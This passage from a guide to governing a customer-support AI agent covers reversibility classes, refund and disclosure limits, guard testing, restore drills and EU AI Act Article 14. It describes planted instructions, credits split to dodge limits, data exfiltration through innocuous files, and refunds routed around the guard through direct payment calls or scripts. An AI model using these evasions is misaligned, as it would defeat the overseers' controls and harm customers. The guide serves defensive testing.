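The shop only has an estimate of p. Its decision on the database edit depends on whether p is 1% or 1.3%, but showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1% would take 299 correct calls in a row, checked by someone who misses no errors. A new version of the model could then change p. If two responses have nearly the same cost, the shop should choose the one that does less damage when the estimate is wrong.

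An attacker makes the average even less useful. Planted instructions might affect no conversations for months and then every conversation that reads a certain page. The attacker will also look for the most harmful call that the policy allows and try to hide it, so p and H rise together while q falls. For any call that outsiders could trigger, the shop should work out the worst total loss and cap it with a fixed rule. A limit of 100 euros per refund isn't enough if an attacker can trigger 1,000 refunds, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

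Fixed rules should cover some harms before anyone compares expected costs. One kind is a loss the business couldn't survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 million euros has an expected cost of 20 euros, the same as one review, but the loss would bankrupt the shop. Another kind falls on people who never agreed to the risk. If the agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, faster support for everyone else doesn't make up for it.

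### A policy for the support agent

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides a five-class scale that a company can start from, ranging from R0 for read-only tools to R4, which includes any message meant for outsiders. By default, the guard asks a person about actions in R2 and above and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's usual rules. An unknown tool counts as R4. A company can lower a file edit to R1 by saving the old version first, but the guard must have confirmation that the copy exists before the edit runs. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

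These labels need a second rating. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the original list and 67 were stricter. The disagreements were partly about whether to count outside observers and who could carry out the recovery.

The shop also has to consider amounts and recipients, which a label for the whole tool leaves out. The limits in this table are examples.

| Action | Response | Check or preparation | If it was wrong |
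|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Allow | The order belongs to this customer | Nobody can take back what the customer has read |
| Refund or credit, up to 100 euros in total per order | Allow, but hold the money for two hours | The payment exists and the carrier reports the parcel lost | Cancel before the money leaves |
| Refund or credit that takes the total above 100 euros | Pause | Show the supervisor the payment, earlier refunds and parcel status | Ask the customer to return the money |
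| Refund of more than the customer paid | Block | – | – |
| Edit one customer's record | Allow | Save the old value and confirm the copy | Restore it if nobody has changed it since |
| Edit several customers' records | Pause | The same, plus a list of the customers | The same, record by record |
| Standard email to the customer's address on file | Allow, but hold until the task ends | The facts in the email match the shop's records | Send a correction |
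| Customer data to any other address | Block | – | – |
| Any tool not listed here | Block | – | – |

The agent sends the standard email without review, even though nobody can unsend it, because it can do little harm. If a wrong confirmation costs the shop 50 euros in apologies, sending an email without review costs an average of 50 cents, compared with 20 euros for a review.

Refunds and credits share one limit because an agent could otherwise replace a large refund with several small credits. To prevent this, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires approval for any action that hands out value, whichever tool the agent uses. If the shop wants small refunds to run without approval, the guard also has to keep a running total of refunds and credits.

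The rule against sending customer data elsewhere depends on what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi's guard applies such a rule by putting any call that could send data out into R4 once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have required confirmation for that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that requires confirmation for every change would have done so in 18. The guard would have covered the other 11 only because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data.

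A call can also need review for reasons not listed in the table. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard model that refers a call to a person when a safety-relevant detail is missing or the authority for the action is secondhand. If a customer writes "my wife says you can change the address on her account", the shop should pause the edit, even though it affects only one record. In the same design, the guard's memory of earlier cases can influence a borderline decision but can never turn a refusal into permission.

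### Dangerous calls and harmless traffic

The shop should test the policy on a copy of its systems before the agent handles real customers. It can start with dangerous calls for every row of the policy table. Besides obvious attacks, these should include a refund to the wrong customer with a similar name, a large credit split into several smaller ones, and a customer list that the agent first copies into a harmless-looking file. As with clean approvals, if the policy misses none of 59 randomly chosen calls of one kind, the shop can rule out a miss rate above 5% for that kind with 95% confidence.

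Some of the seeded calls should go straight to the supervisors' queue, mixed with ordinary requests and spread over the day. This measures m for the supervisors who will review the agent's requests.

If the guard misses a call that breaks an exact limit, the shop should add or repair a fixed rule. If it misses a call that looks fine on its own, the guard probably needs more information, such as who owns the order. If the supervisors miss more bad calls than the cost comparison allows, the shop should improve what the prompt shows them or send them fewer prompts. If that doesn't help, the shop should stop counting the pause as protection.

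To measure how often the policy interferes with legitimate work, the shop can replay a month of real, harmless calls and count those that the guard would have blocked or paused. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends a target range for the share of calls that go to a person, because too few reviews can be as bad as too many. It also recommends reporting the guard's delay as a fraction of the time the action would take without it.

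In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, 1,000 customer conversations a day would need over 14 hours of review at 33 seconds per prompt. Only 119 of the harmless runs succeeded without making a call that would have triggered a prompt. If the shop gets a similar result, it should look for the rule that triggers most of the prompts and replace it with an exact check or a saved copy.

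A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded run continues as before, but an experiment that assigns reviews at random can. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) gave each agent turn with tool calls a one-half chance of being reviewed before the calls ran. The reviewer was another language model, which could approve the calls or replace them with a single call or a message to the user. The shop could randomly assign reviews to small refunds and compare the results with and without review. If review doesn't improve the results, the shop can drop it for those refunds. It should not randomize the review of dangerous calls on live systems.

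### Coverage and guard outages

The first two tests cover only calls that reach the guard. In a coverage run, a script tries to issue a refund by every available route: the refund tool, a direct request to the payment provider, a shell script and a scheduled job. As in guardscope, the shop should compare the guard's log with an independent record, in this case the payment provider's books. A refund that appears in the books but not in the log bypassed the guard. The shop has to close the route it took, for example by keeping the payment key where only the guard can use it, because stricter rules affect only the calls that reach the guard.

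The shop should also test how the guard fails by stopping it, delaying its answer beyond the time limit, making it return a badly formatted verdict, and restarting it while a refund is waiting for approval. Products may handle each failure differently, so one successful test doesn't cover the others. Refunds should not run in any of these cases, though order lookups might. If a refund runs without a verdict, the shop should change the failure setting or move the check into the payment code. If a restart sends the refund twice, the fault is in how the harness stores approvals.

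The shop can also test for tool failures by making refund calls fail before they run or after they have taken effect, as in the Atomix tests. A duplicate refund would mean that the harness doesn't recognize a repeated request.

### Restore drills

The cost comparison assumes that somebody notices nine out of ten bad database edits in time and that the undo leaves only 5% of the harm. A restore drill tests these assumptions:

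1. On a copy of the live systems, a script makes a wrong change, such as entering the same postcode for 300 customers.
2. A colleague then makes a few legitimate changes to the same records.
3. The organizers don't warn the staff on duty. They record when someone notices, when that person reaches somebody with the right to restore the data, and when the restoration is finished.
4. They compare the result with the correct final state, in which the wrong postcodes are gone and the colleague's changes remain.
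5. They record the residue, which includes data that is still wrong, legitimate work that the restoration erased, and effects that nobody could reverse.

Step 2 is easy to leave out, but without it a restoration that destroys later work can appear to have succeeded. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file always brought back the original text, but it also erased anything a colleague had added since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its state from before the agent started, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

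The experiments also showed that if the agent committed code in the middle of a merge, the usual documented Git command for reversing the commit didn't restore the record of the unfinished merge. A drill should therefore include awkward starting conditions as well as a clean one.

After the restoration, the organizers should let the agent continue and see whether it repeats the mistake. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed agent runs, something flagged an error in 29, but no response fully removed the mistaken state. Typically, the agent made a new plan that still relied on the false belief. If the shop's agent does this, someone has to correct its notes or instructions as well as restore the database.

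These results affect which response to choose. With the figures used here, pausing the database edit becomes cheaper than allowing it if q is below 85%, or if the residue is more than about 10% of the harm. If the whole process takes longer than the undo window, the shop should treat the edit as irreversible. L then rises to 20,000 euros, which puts the edit in the same row as the email.

Whenever the shop replaces the model, adds a tool or switches providers, it should repeat the tests that the change could affect. It also needs to repeat the drills from time to time even when it has changed nothing, because an outside service can change what it keeps, as Railway did with deleted volumes.

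### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some companies will have a legal duty to let people interrupt an AI system and reverse what it produces. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text as of July 27, 2026. A provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things. Two of them concern stopping and undoing:

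- They must be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- They must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. An approval button alone may not achieve that, because people approve many dangerous commands.

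Article 14 doesn't set a period in which actions must be reversible or explain how to reverse an effect such as a sent email. A sensible reading is that a provider should make actions reversible where possible and let people intervene earlier where they aren't. The words "safe state" also suggest that stopping the model isn't always enough. If someone presses the stop button after the agent has cancelled an old order but before it has placed the replacement, the customer has no order. A company can test for this by stopping the agent between such steps during a restore drill.

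The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article now applies from December 2, 2027 to high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The original general date was August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The summary lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. An agent that refunds lost lamps is therefore probably outside Article 14, but one that screens the shop's job applicants could fall under it.

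High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
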